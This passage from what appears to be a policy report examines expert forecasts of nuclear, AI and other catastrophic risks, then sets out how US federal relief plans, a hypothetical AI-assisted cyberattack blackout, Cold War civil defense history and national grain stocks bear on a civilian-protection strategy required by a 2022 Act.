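| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of two to four for catastrophe and a factor of seven for extinction. They had already heard each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with those arguments can't explain all of the disagreement.

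Both groups gave far lower numbers than Hellman, partly because they answered a different question. A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people and still fall well short of the tournament's threshold of 10 percent of humanity. The tournament's definition is more useful for a global total, but a war that destroyed ten American cities would be a catastrophic incident for FEMA whether or not it met that threshold. Hellman's question may therefore be closer to what a relief planner needs to know.

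The assessment's table seems to misstate Toby Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe through nuclear war. It lists 0.01 percent over about a century, but *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which reproduces a philosopher's figures that match Ord's, lists about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. A tenfold error in such a table is easy to miss because no reader has experience that would make the wrong number look odd.

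In a 2023 study of methods for analyzing nuclear risk, quoted by Willis and colleagues, the National Academies concluded that nuclear war and nuclear terrorism have been so rare that there is "little direct evidence" for estimating the probability of either. This is a strong objection to presenting any figure in the table as a measurement, but a weaker one to asking experts for their judgment, which is all the Act requires.

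### What AI researchers expect

The assessment cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2019 and 2022. The largest published survey in the series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), came too late for the assessment's literature search. It covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the group behind the series, ran another round in 2024. The newest expert panel with published results is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June 2026.

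| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | Similar question | 2% |
| 2022 | 559 | Same as 2016 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | Same as 2016 | 5% |
| 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 655 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
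| 2023 | 661 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2050 | 1% if progress to 2030 is slow, 5% if it is rapid |

The medians are very stable, but almost none of these questions matches the one Congress asked. Respondents to the question about extremely bad outcomes had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That question had no date, though the 100-year version does. A 5 percent risk over 100 years, spread evenly, is about 1.5 percent over 30, but AI is changing too fast for a constant yearly rate to make much sense.

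The median also doesn't show how high the most worried respondents' estimates were. On the general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. An official who gave every respondent's view equal weight would use the mean, which is about three times as high. Neither figure is wrong, but a report that gave only one would be misleading.

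The 2026 panel is more useful for the Act because it has dates and a clear threshold. Its estimates also depend on how fast AI advances by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by then, and the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimate was 10 percent. For that scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI.

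The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Panelists most often expected an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Emergency managers can prepare for both, and the odds are high enough that they should.

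These figures allow a rough estimate of the total probability, which the assessment left out. The tournament's estimates for nuclear catastrophe by 2050 are 0.83 and 3.4 percent, and the 2026 panel's estimates for AI by the same year are 1 and 5 percent. If the threats are independent, combining these with 0.2 percent for a supereruption gives a total of about 2 percent using the low figures and 8 percent using the high ones. This total omits pandemics and climate change, mixes forecasts made four years apart, and may count a nuclear war started by AI twice. It is still more informative than no total, because readers can see which numbers went into it and replace them.

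### How wording and selection change the answers

Small changes to a question can greatly alter the answers. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which the tournament's researchers asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI. When the question included example odds of other rare events, people's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

AI researchers are probably more used to numbers, but wording affects them too. In the 2023 survey, the group asked about people losing control of AI gave a median of 10 percent, while the group asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way gave 5 percent. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent.

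Questions about timing had the same problem. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked another group when every occupation would be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

People can also misread the answers. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel used in 2026, the institute first reported one result as a plain probability. The panelists had instead forecast their colleagues' opinions, predicting what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. Their average answer was 23 percent. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

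Estimates depend as much on who answers as on what they read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the median for AI researchers. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. The researchers also noted that the wording differed slightly and that AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

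Lists of famous people's estimates are even worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from below 0.01 percent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people on the list did not answer the same question, and some meant extinction while others meant a permanent loss of power. The list does show that AI experts disagree.

Critics have suspected the AI researcher surveys of the same bias, since only 15 percent of the people contacted in 2023 took part. The survey's leader gives a good reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, everyone was offered payment, and about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines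 also gave a median of 5 percent, so worried activists can't be the reason for the headline figure.

But that result also makes it unclear what the figure means. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may partly be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Specialists in AI safety know the arguments better, but they are partly self-selected, since many chose the field because they were already worried.

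### Forecasts that nobody can score

Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained. People who forecast human extinction get no such feedback, because no one would be left to check the forecasts if it happened, and survival provides very little evidence about whose forecasts were right.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next 30 years at 1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. If 30 years pass without one, the first expert will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 95 percent. An observer who had trusted both equally would now favor the first by only about 51 to 49. It would take many centuries of such forecasts to judge with any confidence which expert was more accurate.

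In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-range questions and found that the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Their similar accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer either group's estimates for 2100. The shared mistake is a reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that assume slow progress, though faster progress could also bring better defenses.

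Even for a near-term forecast, the result can depend on a detail of the question's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI model on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030. The export-control order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

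Experts also change their minds quickly. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 they put that date at 2060, and in the 2023 survey they put it at 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the last two surveys, so it made sense to update. But a federal assessment that used the 2022 figure would have been out of date 14 months later.

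### The case for giving numbers anyway

Governments cannot avoid estimating these risks, because every budget decision implies an estimate. A country that spends nothing on preparing for a supereruption is acting as though the risk were close to zero or preparation were useless. AI Impacts makes this argument about AI policy, where rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on how much good and harm it will do. Since officials have to make such bets, the public should be able to see the probabilities they use.

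Verbal estimates are also easy to misunderstand. The 2024 assessment rates the chance that climate change threatens civilization as "low, but not zero". One reader could take that to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in a million, and both could approve the sentence without noticing that they disagreed, which a numerical estimate would reveal.

Probability estimates also make it possible to compare ways of reducing risk. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose ranking options by how much each reduces the probability of catastrophe, divided by its cost. This avoids having to put a value on civilization, since the same value would appear in every comparison and cancel out. But it treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so preventing one that kills a tenth of humanity scores the same as preventing extinction. It also ignores relief, which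 saves lives without making a catastrophe less likely, so FEMA would need to count the deaths avoided instead.

Economists have also estimated the monetary value of reducing these risks. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) models halving all the risks that humans cause, wholly or in part, over the next 100 years, and finds substantial benefits. It counts a life in the distant future as much as a life today. That choice matters a great deal because economists usually discount later benefits. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5 percent of its value, and benefits to people living a thousand years from now count for almost nothing.

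The study's inputs are also shaky. One of its sources puts the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at about 1 in 100 million. Another puts the limit for all natural causes combined at about 1 in a billion, which is ten times lower even though it should include asteroids and comets. The economists accept both figures as rough approximations and use expert opinion to narrow the range for human-made risks. Their calculation is useful for showing which assumptions most affect the result, but it can't be more reliable than the opinions it starts from.

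The study reviews a 2025 work by Shulman and Thornley, who use standard cost-benefit analysis to conclude that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. Their case does not depend on effects in the distant future. The study also reviews a 2022 work in which Kemp and colleagues argued that expected-value calculations are not enough for catastrophic climate change, because of tipping points and deep uncertainty.

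### What to do when experts differ a hundredfold

In a hypothetical example, one group of experts puts the 30-year risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people, at 5 percent, and another group puts it at 0.05 percent. In the same example, FEMA is considering a relief program that would prevent a tenth of the deaths. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, and the table uses $10 million.

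| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 170,000 | 1,700 |
| Value of those lives | $1.7 trillion | $17 billion |
| Is a $1 billion program worth it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a $1 trillion program worth it? | Yes | No |

The $1 billion program passes the test on either estimate, because it would break even at a risk of only about 0.003 percent. The $1 trillion program would break even at a risk of about 3 percent, which falls between the two estimates, so whether it passes depends on which estimate the agency uses. An agency can calculate such a threshold before it asks any expert for a forecast. It can then ask whether the risk is above or below the threshold, which is easier to answer than how large the risk is.

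A supporter of probabilities would decide on the expensive program by combining the two estimates. If both groups are trusted equally, the average risk is about 2.5 percent, just under the break-even point, so the program would be rejected. Trusting the pessimists slightly more would reverse that decision. A $1 trillion choice would then depend on which experts to believe, and there is almost no evidence for judging that.

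In methods for decisions under deep uncertainty, analysts test a plan against many possible futures, without first deciding how likely each one is, and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is best in the future they consider most likely. Willis and colleagues also recommend plans that can adapt. FEMA might begin with the $1 billion program, decide in advance which warning signs would justify more, and design the first stage so that it can grow. Because expert forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, this is better advice than building the $1 trillion program at once or dismissing it.

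These methods still depend on judgments about probability. Planners have to choose which futures to test, and a planner who leaves out an alien invasion has judged it too unlikely to matter. Without some idea of likelihood, they would need a plan that survives everything, which no government could afford. Stress tests also can't show how to divide a fixed budget between a threat that might strike once in a century and one that might strike once in ten million years.

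The two approaches therefore work best together. An assessment could give a range of probabilities for each threat, name the groups that gave them, and show which decisions change within that range. That would satisfy the Act's requirement for expert estimates without implying that the experts agree. It would also draw attention to the example's assumption that the relief program would prevent a tenth of the deaths. That figure is just as uncertain as the risk itself, and none of these surveys included a question about whether a real program could achieve it.

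## What a civilian-protection plan must contain

Whether a relief program could prevent a tenth of the deaths in a catastrophe depends on the program's plan. The 2022 Act lists what that plan must cover and, more unusually, what help planners must assume will be unavailable. Existing federal plans rely on much of that help, though parts of them are worth keeping.

### The required elements

The strategy must first describe how the federal government will meet basic needs, from food and water to public safety. Congress set no quantities, such as days of food per person, so planners have to choose them, and a strategy could mention every need on the list without requiring any stockpiles.

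Under the U.S. Code, the strategy must also explain how federal agencies will work with state and local governments, Indian tribal governments, disaster relief agencies and managers, National Guards, police and other first responders, and nonprofit relief services. The Code includes private companies in the strategy's general purpose but omits them from this list. This is odd because companies own most of the energy system and run the phone networks and supermarkets. A useful strategy would settle in advance, for example, which hospitals a fuel company should supply first.

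Third, the plan must help people look after themselves. The government should issue readiness alerts when a threat rises, increase the domestic supply of critical goods, and tell the public what services to expect. Alerts suit dangers that build up visibly, such as a nuclear crisis, but a cyberattack may come without warning, so people need to know beforehand where to find water. The Act also aims for "non-reliance on government relief", which is realistic for families with enough stored food but not for people who need dialysis.

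*Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization CNA, describes two legal tools the government already has for securing critical goods under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Officials can require companies to prioritize emergency orders, and they can make voluntary agreements with companies before a crisis that give those companies limited protection from antitrust law. But a factory without electricity can't fill a priority order, so some goods have to be stored in advance.

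The strategy must also include agreements with allies. FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025) notes that the energy industry relies on imported equipment, such as large power transformers. An agreement could give American orders priority after a disaster confined to North America. It would help much less after a supereruption, when the allies would be short of food too.

Finally, planners must explain how the strategy would work if infrastructure stayed down for a long time, and which legal powers agencies would use. Identifying those powers may be the hardest task, since the Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security almost no new authority. Planners would have to match every promised action with an existing law and tell Congress where there isn't one.

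### Five kinds of help that planners must do without

Congress added five assumptions to make the strategy "operationally viable". Each removes part of the ordinary response.

The first is that a catastrophe has knocked out "multiple levels" of critical infrastructure, a phrase the Act doesn't define. After most disasters, one working system helps repair another. Crews use phones to coordinate and diesel to reach broken lines. FEMA points out that many power plants burn natural gas, while gas pipelines need electricity. If both fail, each is hard to restart without the other.

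The second assumption is that the failures may include transportation, communications, energy, health care and water. People could then lose deliveries of supplies, the ability to call an ambulance, fuel for generators, hospital care and running water. The list is not meant to be complete, but it leaves out food production and banking, both among the 16 critical sectors in FEMA's annex. If banking fails, shops may have food that nobody can pay for. *After the Attack* (2023), from the Washington research institute FDD, criticizes existing federal emergency plans for being "effectively silent" on how to restore the economy.

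Third, planners must assume that state, local and tribal governments are equally affected or largely unable to function. The plan therefore can't rely on governors to request aid, county staff to open shelters, or neighboring states to lend crews. Federal officials would have to find out what people need without local officials to tell them. They might have to hand out supplies through churches, companies and any fire stations still open.

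Fourth, the emergency has already exceeded what those governments can handle. In an ordinary disaster, a governor has to show this before major federal aid begins. Here planners start from that point, so they lose the days in which a response normally grows from local to state to federal. Supplies would have to move before anyone had finished assessing the damage.

The fifth assumption is that the armed forces are fighting or otherwise unable to help much, so most military aircraft, engineers and field hospitals would be unavailable. The National Guard's availability is less clear. The Guard normally answers to governors, but the president can call it into federal service. The Act names it as a partner, yet Thomas and colleagues warn that it may be supporting operations overseas. A careful planner would not rely on its help.

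That leaves civilian federal agencies, companies, charities, allies and the public. FEMA is often stretched. It began the 2025 hurricane season with 12 percent of its disaster workforce available and 710 earlier declarations still open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026).

None of the five assumptions concerns damage to the federal government. A nuclear attack on Washington could make a plan useless if headquarters had to approve every truck. Planners could reduce that risk by letting FEMA's ten regional offices act alone when they lose contact with headquarters.

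The assumptions may leave officials little to plan with, but they don't rule out all help from state governments and the military. State governments are "largely" inoperable, and the military can't help "in a significant manner". The assumptions are best read as requiring a plan that keeps people alive without this help and uses whatever turns out to be available.

### Lessons from Cold War civil defense

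American officials have planned for such conditions before. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, describes Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus, a 1950s plan for running the government after an attack in which several hundred nuclear warheads exploded on the mainland almost at once.

*How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* (Lucie, 2019) explains that US planners in the early 1950s expected Soviet bombers and prepared to evacuate cities. They turned to shelters once long-range missiles cut the warning time. In the 1980s they returned to evacuation with a program to move people from likely targets to the countryside. The program could work only if a crisis built up slowly, the roads stayed open, and rural towns could feed the arrivals.

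Congress rarely gave civil defense more than $200 million a year, which was about a dollar per American in the early 1960s. Funding rose once to almost $1 billion, during the tensions of those years. Governors and state emergency managers preferred to use the money for natural disasters, which struck every year. By the 1970s, "dual use" of the money for war and natural disasters had become a priority, and a 1980 change to the civil defense law formally allowed it.

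The Soviet collapse removed the main reason for the civil defense program, and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 exposed FEMA's weakness in ordinary disasters. Nearly half the agency was then working on civil defense and other military-related tasks. In November 1993 its director, James Lee Witt, ended civil defense and reorganized FEMA around natural disasters. The next year Congress repealed the 1950 civil defense law and moved the remaining provisions into Title VI of the Stafford Act. Officials have hardly used them since.

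Nobody knows how many people the shelters or evacuations would have saved, because the attack never came. The budget record gives clearer evidence that a program useful only in a war will probably lose money to programs that deal with this year's floods.

### Existing plans and the help they need

The Department of Homeland Security's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004) came closest to dropping the usual practice of waiting for a request before sending help. Once the Secretary declared a catastrophic incident, agencies would send medical teams, rescue crews and supplies toward it without waiting for a full damage assessment. Officials accepted that they might not understand the situation clearly for 24 to 48 hours or longer.

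But the supplies would normally stop at a staging area until state or local commanders asked for them. If those commanders were dead or out of contact, full trucks could sit a few miles from hungry people. The annex allowed officials to suspend normal request procedures in extreme circumstances. A new strategy could make that suspension automatic, for example by releasing supplies if nobody had heard from a state within 24 hours.

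The 2004 annex was also designed for a smaller disaster than those the Act covers. It assumed casualties and displaced people "possibly in the tens of thousands", and warned that several incidents at once could make the federal response smaller and slower. It listed the Defense Department among the agencies that would help. In 2008, FEMA led the replacement of the National Response Plan, which included the annex.

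The main document today is the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan. FEMA describes it as a federal plan for supporting all levels of government, with annexes for particular dangers, including biological incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, power outages, and food and agriculture incidents. Because the plan supports other governments, its annexes work best when those governments still function, which is a serious weakness after a nuclear war or in a pandemic that has sickened officials everywhere.

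The power outage annex is the most useful one for a catastrophe. FEMA designed it for outages that last more than 72 hours and leave millions of people without electricity. It leaves the repair of the grid to the utilities and concentrates on keeping people alive. Since there would not be enough help for everyone, officials would divide it up as follows:

- They would first support essential services in places likely to regain power within two weeks, so that these places could take in people from elsewhere.
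- They would then help the areas with the next-shortest outages.
- In areas facing the longest outages, they would concentrate on dense populations and on people who could not leave.

This is a hard but defensible way to save the most people, and few other federal plans describe shortages so plainly. But FEMA expects utilities to borrow crews from each other, governors to activate the National Guard and ask for federal aid, the military to assist, and equipment to arrive from abroad. The annex says that utilities' mutual aid may run out but doesn't explain what would replace it.

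| Plan | Help it relies on | Why that help may be missing under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War evacuation | Warning time, open roads, host towns | Transportation and local government have failed |
| 2004 Catastrophic Incident Annex | State or local requests, military support | States are inoperable and the military is busy |
| Response and Recovery plan | Governments able to use federal support | State and local governments are inoperable |
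| Biological and nuclear annexes | The same base plan | State and local governments are inoperable |
| Power outage annex | Governors' requests, borrowed crews, Guard, military, imports | States, transportation and the military are unavailable |

### A cyberattack that blacks out many states

In a hypothetical case, attackers use AI to hack into power and phone companies in January and shut down both services in 20 states for four weeks.

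Nobody has carried out an attack on this scale. According to an older memo from the Council on Foreign Relations, disrupting the US grid would be "extremely difficult but not impossible", requiring months of planning and a team with a broad range of expertise. The British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that AI has since made the expertise easier to obtain, although they did not include power station machinery. Real attacks have been much milder. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in November 2026 that Iranian operations had historically caused "localized and minimally disruptive effects", according to *Part 1* in andmagazine. He also warned that weak security in essential services could allow worse attacks.

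That month, Newsweek reported that the government had plans for a "black"-level cyberattack. Officials rate cyber incidents from 0 (white) to 5 (black), according to *ΗΠΑ* (2026), an account of the report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Level 5 means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives, and the 20-state blackout would clearly qualify.

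CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) describes how federal agencies would respond to a cyberattack. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of DHS that protects civilian networks. A White House group would first agree on the severity of the attack. If it rated the attack level 3 or higher, agencies would normally set up a joint team. CISA would help protect the affected systems, the FBI and other investigators would pursue the attackers, and the intelligence agencies would share what they knew. A private power company would usually run its own recovery.

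CISA's draft covers only the cyber side of an incident and leaves harm to people to "other processes", so the plan for a black-level attack would not include food or shelter. Officials would have to turn to FEMA's power outage annex for those, and the Act's assumptions would soon cause problems.

In the first days, hospitals and water plants would run on backup generators. FEMA expects about 15 percent of generators to fail after 24 hours of continuous use. The rest would need fuel deliveries, which drivers and dispatchers would have to arrange without phones. Once the phone network's backup batteries ran down, people might be unable to call 911, and governors might be unable to request aid.

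Borrowed repair crews would be less useful than after a hurricane. They can replace poles and wires, but engineers might have to rebuild the control software. Other utilities might also keep their best security staff at home in case they were the next target.

FEMA's two-week triage would also be harder to carry out, because it depends on a forecast of when each area will regain power. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to rebuild a fallen line, but they can't easily predict how long it will take to remove a hidden attacker, who might shut the system down again. An area that expected power in ten days could take in thousands of evacuees and then lose power again. Planners would need to move people more cautiously and keep some supplies in reserve.

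The assumption about the military fits this case well. CISA's draft quotes the agency's former director, Jen Easterly, warning that Chinese hackers were getting into American infrastructure so that they could attack it during a major crisis or conflict. An enemy would therefore have most reason to cause the blackout when the armed forces were busiest.

### Who leads when the Stafford Act doesn't clearly apply

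FEMA assumes that a long blackout will probably result from an incident covered by the Stafford Act. But a cyberattack that caused no fire, flood or explosion would probably qualify only for an emergency declaration, which provides less aid than a major disaster declaration.

According to the Congressional Research Service, this gap arose in 1988, when Congress removed the words "other catastrophe", which could have covered a cyberattack, from the definition of a major disaster. The change followed controversy over President Carter's use of emergency declarations for chemical waste at Love Canal and for the arrival of Cuban refugees.

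Presidents still have a lot of discretion over disaster declarations. President George H. W. Bush refused Alaska's request for one after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, and President Biden refused Ohio's after the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, even though some of the cars had burned. But President Trump approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in every state, the first for an infectious disease. A president might find a way to cover a cyberattack too, but a relief plan should not depend on resolving that legal question during a blackout.

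Without a declaration, the president can choose a lead agency, or the agencies involved can agree on one. In the blackout, several agencies could claim that role, since CISA leads on protecting networks, the Energy Department on electricity, and the health department on hospitals. FEMA could coordinate the response if the president or another agency asked, but the lead agency would normally have to reimburse it, and FEMA could limit its help so that it could still carry out its other duties.

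Confusion over leadership has slowed a response before. After letters containing anthrax reached Congress in 2001, Senator Barbara Mikulski asked who was in charge of the decontamination. The Capitol Police eventually hired an outside consultant to run the response at the Capitol. President Obama's 2016 directive on lead agencies was meant to prevent such confusion, but officials would still have to choose one after an attack had begun.

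Some emergency powers do not require a Stafford declaration. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect or restore the electricity system. These orders could speed up repairs but would not provide food. The civilian-protection strategy should therefore name the lead agency for a blackout and who pays for relief. Since the Act calls for recommendations on new powers, the Secretary could also ask Congress to restore the wording it removed in 1988.

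### Planning by effects or by threat

FEMA's power outage annex is "source agnostic", meaning that it deals with the effects of a blackout whatever the cause. Michael Mabee, who campaigns for a more secure grid, supported this approach in a letter to FEMA, arguing that the cause of a long blackout matters only at high levels of government, not to the town living through it. A FEMA guide (2024) likewise advises local emergency managers to prepare for the effects of a cyber incident on their communities.

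A town can more easily maintain one good plan for losing its water supply than a separate plan for each possible cause. That plan can also work for a danger nobody foresaw, which is valuable when experts disagree so widely about the risks.

The preparations for the year 2000 are a precedent. Officials feared that older computers would misread the date, and FEMA led the planning for emergency services, preparing for many systems to fail in different places at once. But everyone knew the date of that problem and programmers had time to fix it, whereas an attacker would not announce a date or leave time for repairs.

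The cause of a disaster still matters when it changes what people should do. In an ordinary long blackout, FEMA expects many people to leave for places with power. After a nuclear explosion, people downwind are usually safest indoors at first, while radiation from the fallout is most intense, and telling them to leave during that time could kill some of them.

A general relief plan is poorly suited to a pandemic. Crowded shelters and queues for food would spread the disease. Power stations and roads would be undamaged, but too few healthy people might be left to run them. DHS recognized in its 2004 annex that a biological attack might have no defined site and that an outbreak might be well underway before anyone noticed it. There might therefore be no safe area from which to send help. Doctors would also need treatments for that particular disease, and extra food or generators can't replace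 those treatments.

Unlike a natural disaster, an intelligent adversary might study the relief plan and work against it. The attacker could send false instructions, strike a fuel depot that everyone depends on, or wait until a hurricane has used up the reserves. After an earthquake, it usually makes sense to send help quickly and in force. During an attack, officials may need to hold some help back while people are suffering, and decide how much without knowing what the attacker will do next.

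Relief planning has some value against a disaster that might end in extinction, while the disaster is still unfolding. Such a threat may not be recognizable at the start. In its first weeks, a pandemic that could kill nearly everyone might look much like one that could kill 1 percent. Keeping water and food moving while communities isolated themselves could affect how many people survived. Relief planning can't replace prevention, however, and relief has little or no role in the very worst events.

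A common plan for basic needs, with short supplements for threats that require different actions, would probably work best. FEMA's base plan and annexes already have roughly this form. The larger change would be rewriting the common plan to work without governors, borrowed crews or the military.

### The argument over reviving civil defense

Thomas and colleagues argue that the national preparedness system covers natural hazards, terrorism, pandemics and cyber incidents but has no separate scenario for a military attack or coercion by another country. They recommend a national "total defense" plan, led by one federal structure, in which the government, military, companies and citizens share responsibility for defending the country.

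The case for a separate civil defense program rests partly on Hurricane Helene, which struck six states in September 2024. Each state ran its own emergency center, and the arrangements for sharing help were not designed for so many competing demands at once. State and local agencies struggled to staff their operations around the clock. If a disaster in six states can strain this system, a national attack could overwhelm it. But Helene was a natural disaster, so it is better evidence for stronger coordination than for a separate program.

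Opponents of such programs have made two main objections. The older one is that the threat is too remote. In the mid-1990s, according to Lucie, Witt endorsed the conclusion that the need to mobilize for a major conventional war had "virtually vanished". That view was reasonable soon after the Cold War, and it let FEMA concentrate on disasters that were happening. It is much less convincing now that China has expanded its nuclear arsenal and Russia has come to rely more on its own.

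The other objection is that separate plans waste effort. When Congress asked for a plan to keep the economy running after a catastrophe, the Biden administration replied in 2023 that such a plan might duplicate existing ones and cause confusion. FDD answered that the existing plans did not explain how to restore the economy. FDD was right to ask for the missing content, but the administration's worry about confusion was also reasonable. The blackout case already involves CISA, FEMA, the Energy Department and the White House, and a new civil defense agency would be one more body claiming to lead.

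Adding an attack scenario to the existing plans would meet much of CNA's concern without creating a new agency. The 2022 Act takes a similar approach by putting the strategy in an annex and requiring planners to assume that the military may be at war. Supplies and radios that are also useful in hurricanes would be easier to justify in the yearly budget. But a bad hurricane season could use them up just before an attack, so officials would need to set aside a minimum reserve that could not be used for ordinary disasters.

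## Calculations and surveys on food, water, power, shelter and household supplies

The size of an emergency reserve depends on how much people need and how long normal supplies will be missing. Congress listed the basic needs in the 2022 Act without giving quantities, but some of the quantities can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The United States normally holds enough grain to feed everyone in the country for most of a year, so if people went hungry in a disaster, it would usually be because trucks, mills and power stations had stopped. Only a disaster that ruined several harvests would leave the country short of food. Water is a more urgent problem because people need a lot of it and it is heavy to move.

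### How much grain the country needs

Relief agencies commonly plan for 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, which comes to 714 billion kilocalories a day for 340 million people. A kilogram of dry grain provides about 3,500 kilocalories, so each person needs 0.6 kilograms a day and the country needs about 204,000 metric tons a day, or 75 million metric tons a year.

In 2026, a poor year for wheat, the US corn and wheat crops still contained about six times the calories that Americans need. That November, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) cut its estimate of the corn crop to 15.9 billion bushels, according to Bloomberg's *Corn Soars After USDA Cuts American Yield in Another Surprise*. The wheat crop, at 1.53 billion bushels, was the smallest since 1970, according to USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026).

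Stocks are smaller and change with the season. *USDA Reports Higher Corn Stocks* (Martin, 2026) gives the stocks on 1 September and the amounts used over the summer, so the June stocks can be calculated. *November WASDE* (Tenney, 2026) gives USDA's forecast of the stocks left just before the 2027 harvests. The table shows these figures in metric tons, rounded to the nearest five million.

| | Corn | Wheat | Total | Years of calories for the US |
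|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 harvest | 405 | 40 | 445 | 6.0 |
| In store, 1 June 2026 | 135 | 25 | 160 | 2.1 |
| In store, 1 September 2026 | 55 | 50 | 105 | 1.4 |
| Forecast leftovers before the 2027 harvests | 45 | 20 | 65 | 0.9 |

Grain stock figures are among the best numbers in this subject because inspectors can check the bins, but they still contain errors. In October, USDA raised its figure for corn left over from the previous season by 173 million bushels, enough to feed the country for about three weeks. Bloomberg reports that farmers have complained about the agency's accuracy and have been answering fewer of its surveys.

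The rest of the world has less food in reserve. USDA's October forecasts of leftover wheat, corn and rice total about 755 million tons worldwide, enough to feed 8.3 billion people for five months.

### Why the grain might not reach people

In its May forecast, USDA expected livestock to eat 6.1 billion bushels of corn in the 2026–27 season and ethanol plants to use another 5.6 billion. Together that is 72 percent of the corn Americans use or export, and it contains four times the calories the whole population needs in a year. Officials could turn much of it into human food, but they would first have to decide to stop feeding it to livestock.

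The stored grain then has to be moved to where people live. Farmers held about a third of the corn and wheat in store on 1 September, much of it far from any large city. If each truck carries 20 tons, the country's daily ration fills about 10,000 trucks. With four-day round trips, the job needs about 40,000 trucks, a small part of the national fleet. Railroads could do it with about 20 long trains a day. The vehicles exist, but the drivers need diesel, working phones, passable roads and some assurance that they will be paid.

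Milling is a tighter limit because flour mills are sized for current demand. Americans eat about 960 million bushels (26 million tons) of wheat a year, about a third of the grain they would need if they ate nothing else, and the flour mills couldn't grind the rest. Feed mills could grind corn if they had electricity. People can also boil whole grain, but that takes clean water and plenty of fuel, and many households would have neither in a long blackout.

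A grain ration also has to keep people healthy. People living mostly on corn need it treated with lime or supplemented with other foods to prevent pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that killed thousands of people in the American South in the early 20th century. Babies need different food. These problems are minor in a two-week emergency but become serious after a few months.

The calculation shows that FEMA has little reason to stockpile a year's grain for an ordinary catastrophe, since the grain already exists. The money would be better spent on fuel reserves, generators for mills, and agreements with railroads and grain companies. Officials could test much of this by moving a few days' rations from one group of grain elevators to one city without using the normal ordering systems, though they couldn't test whether deliveries would work for every city at once.

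### Harvests after a nuclear war

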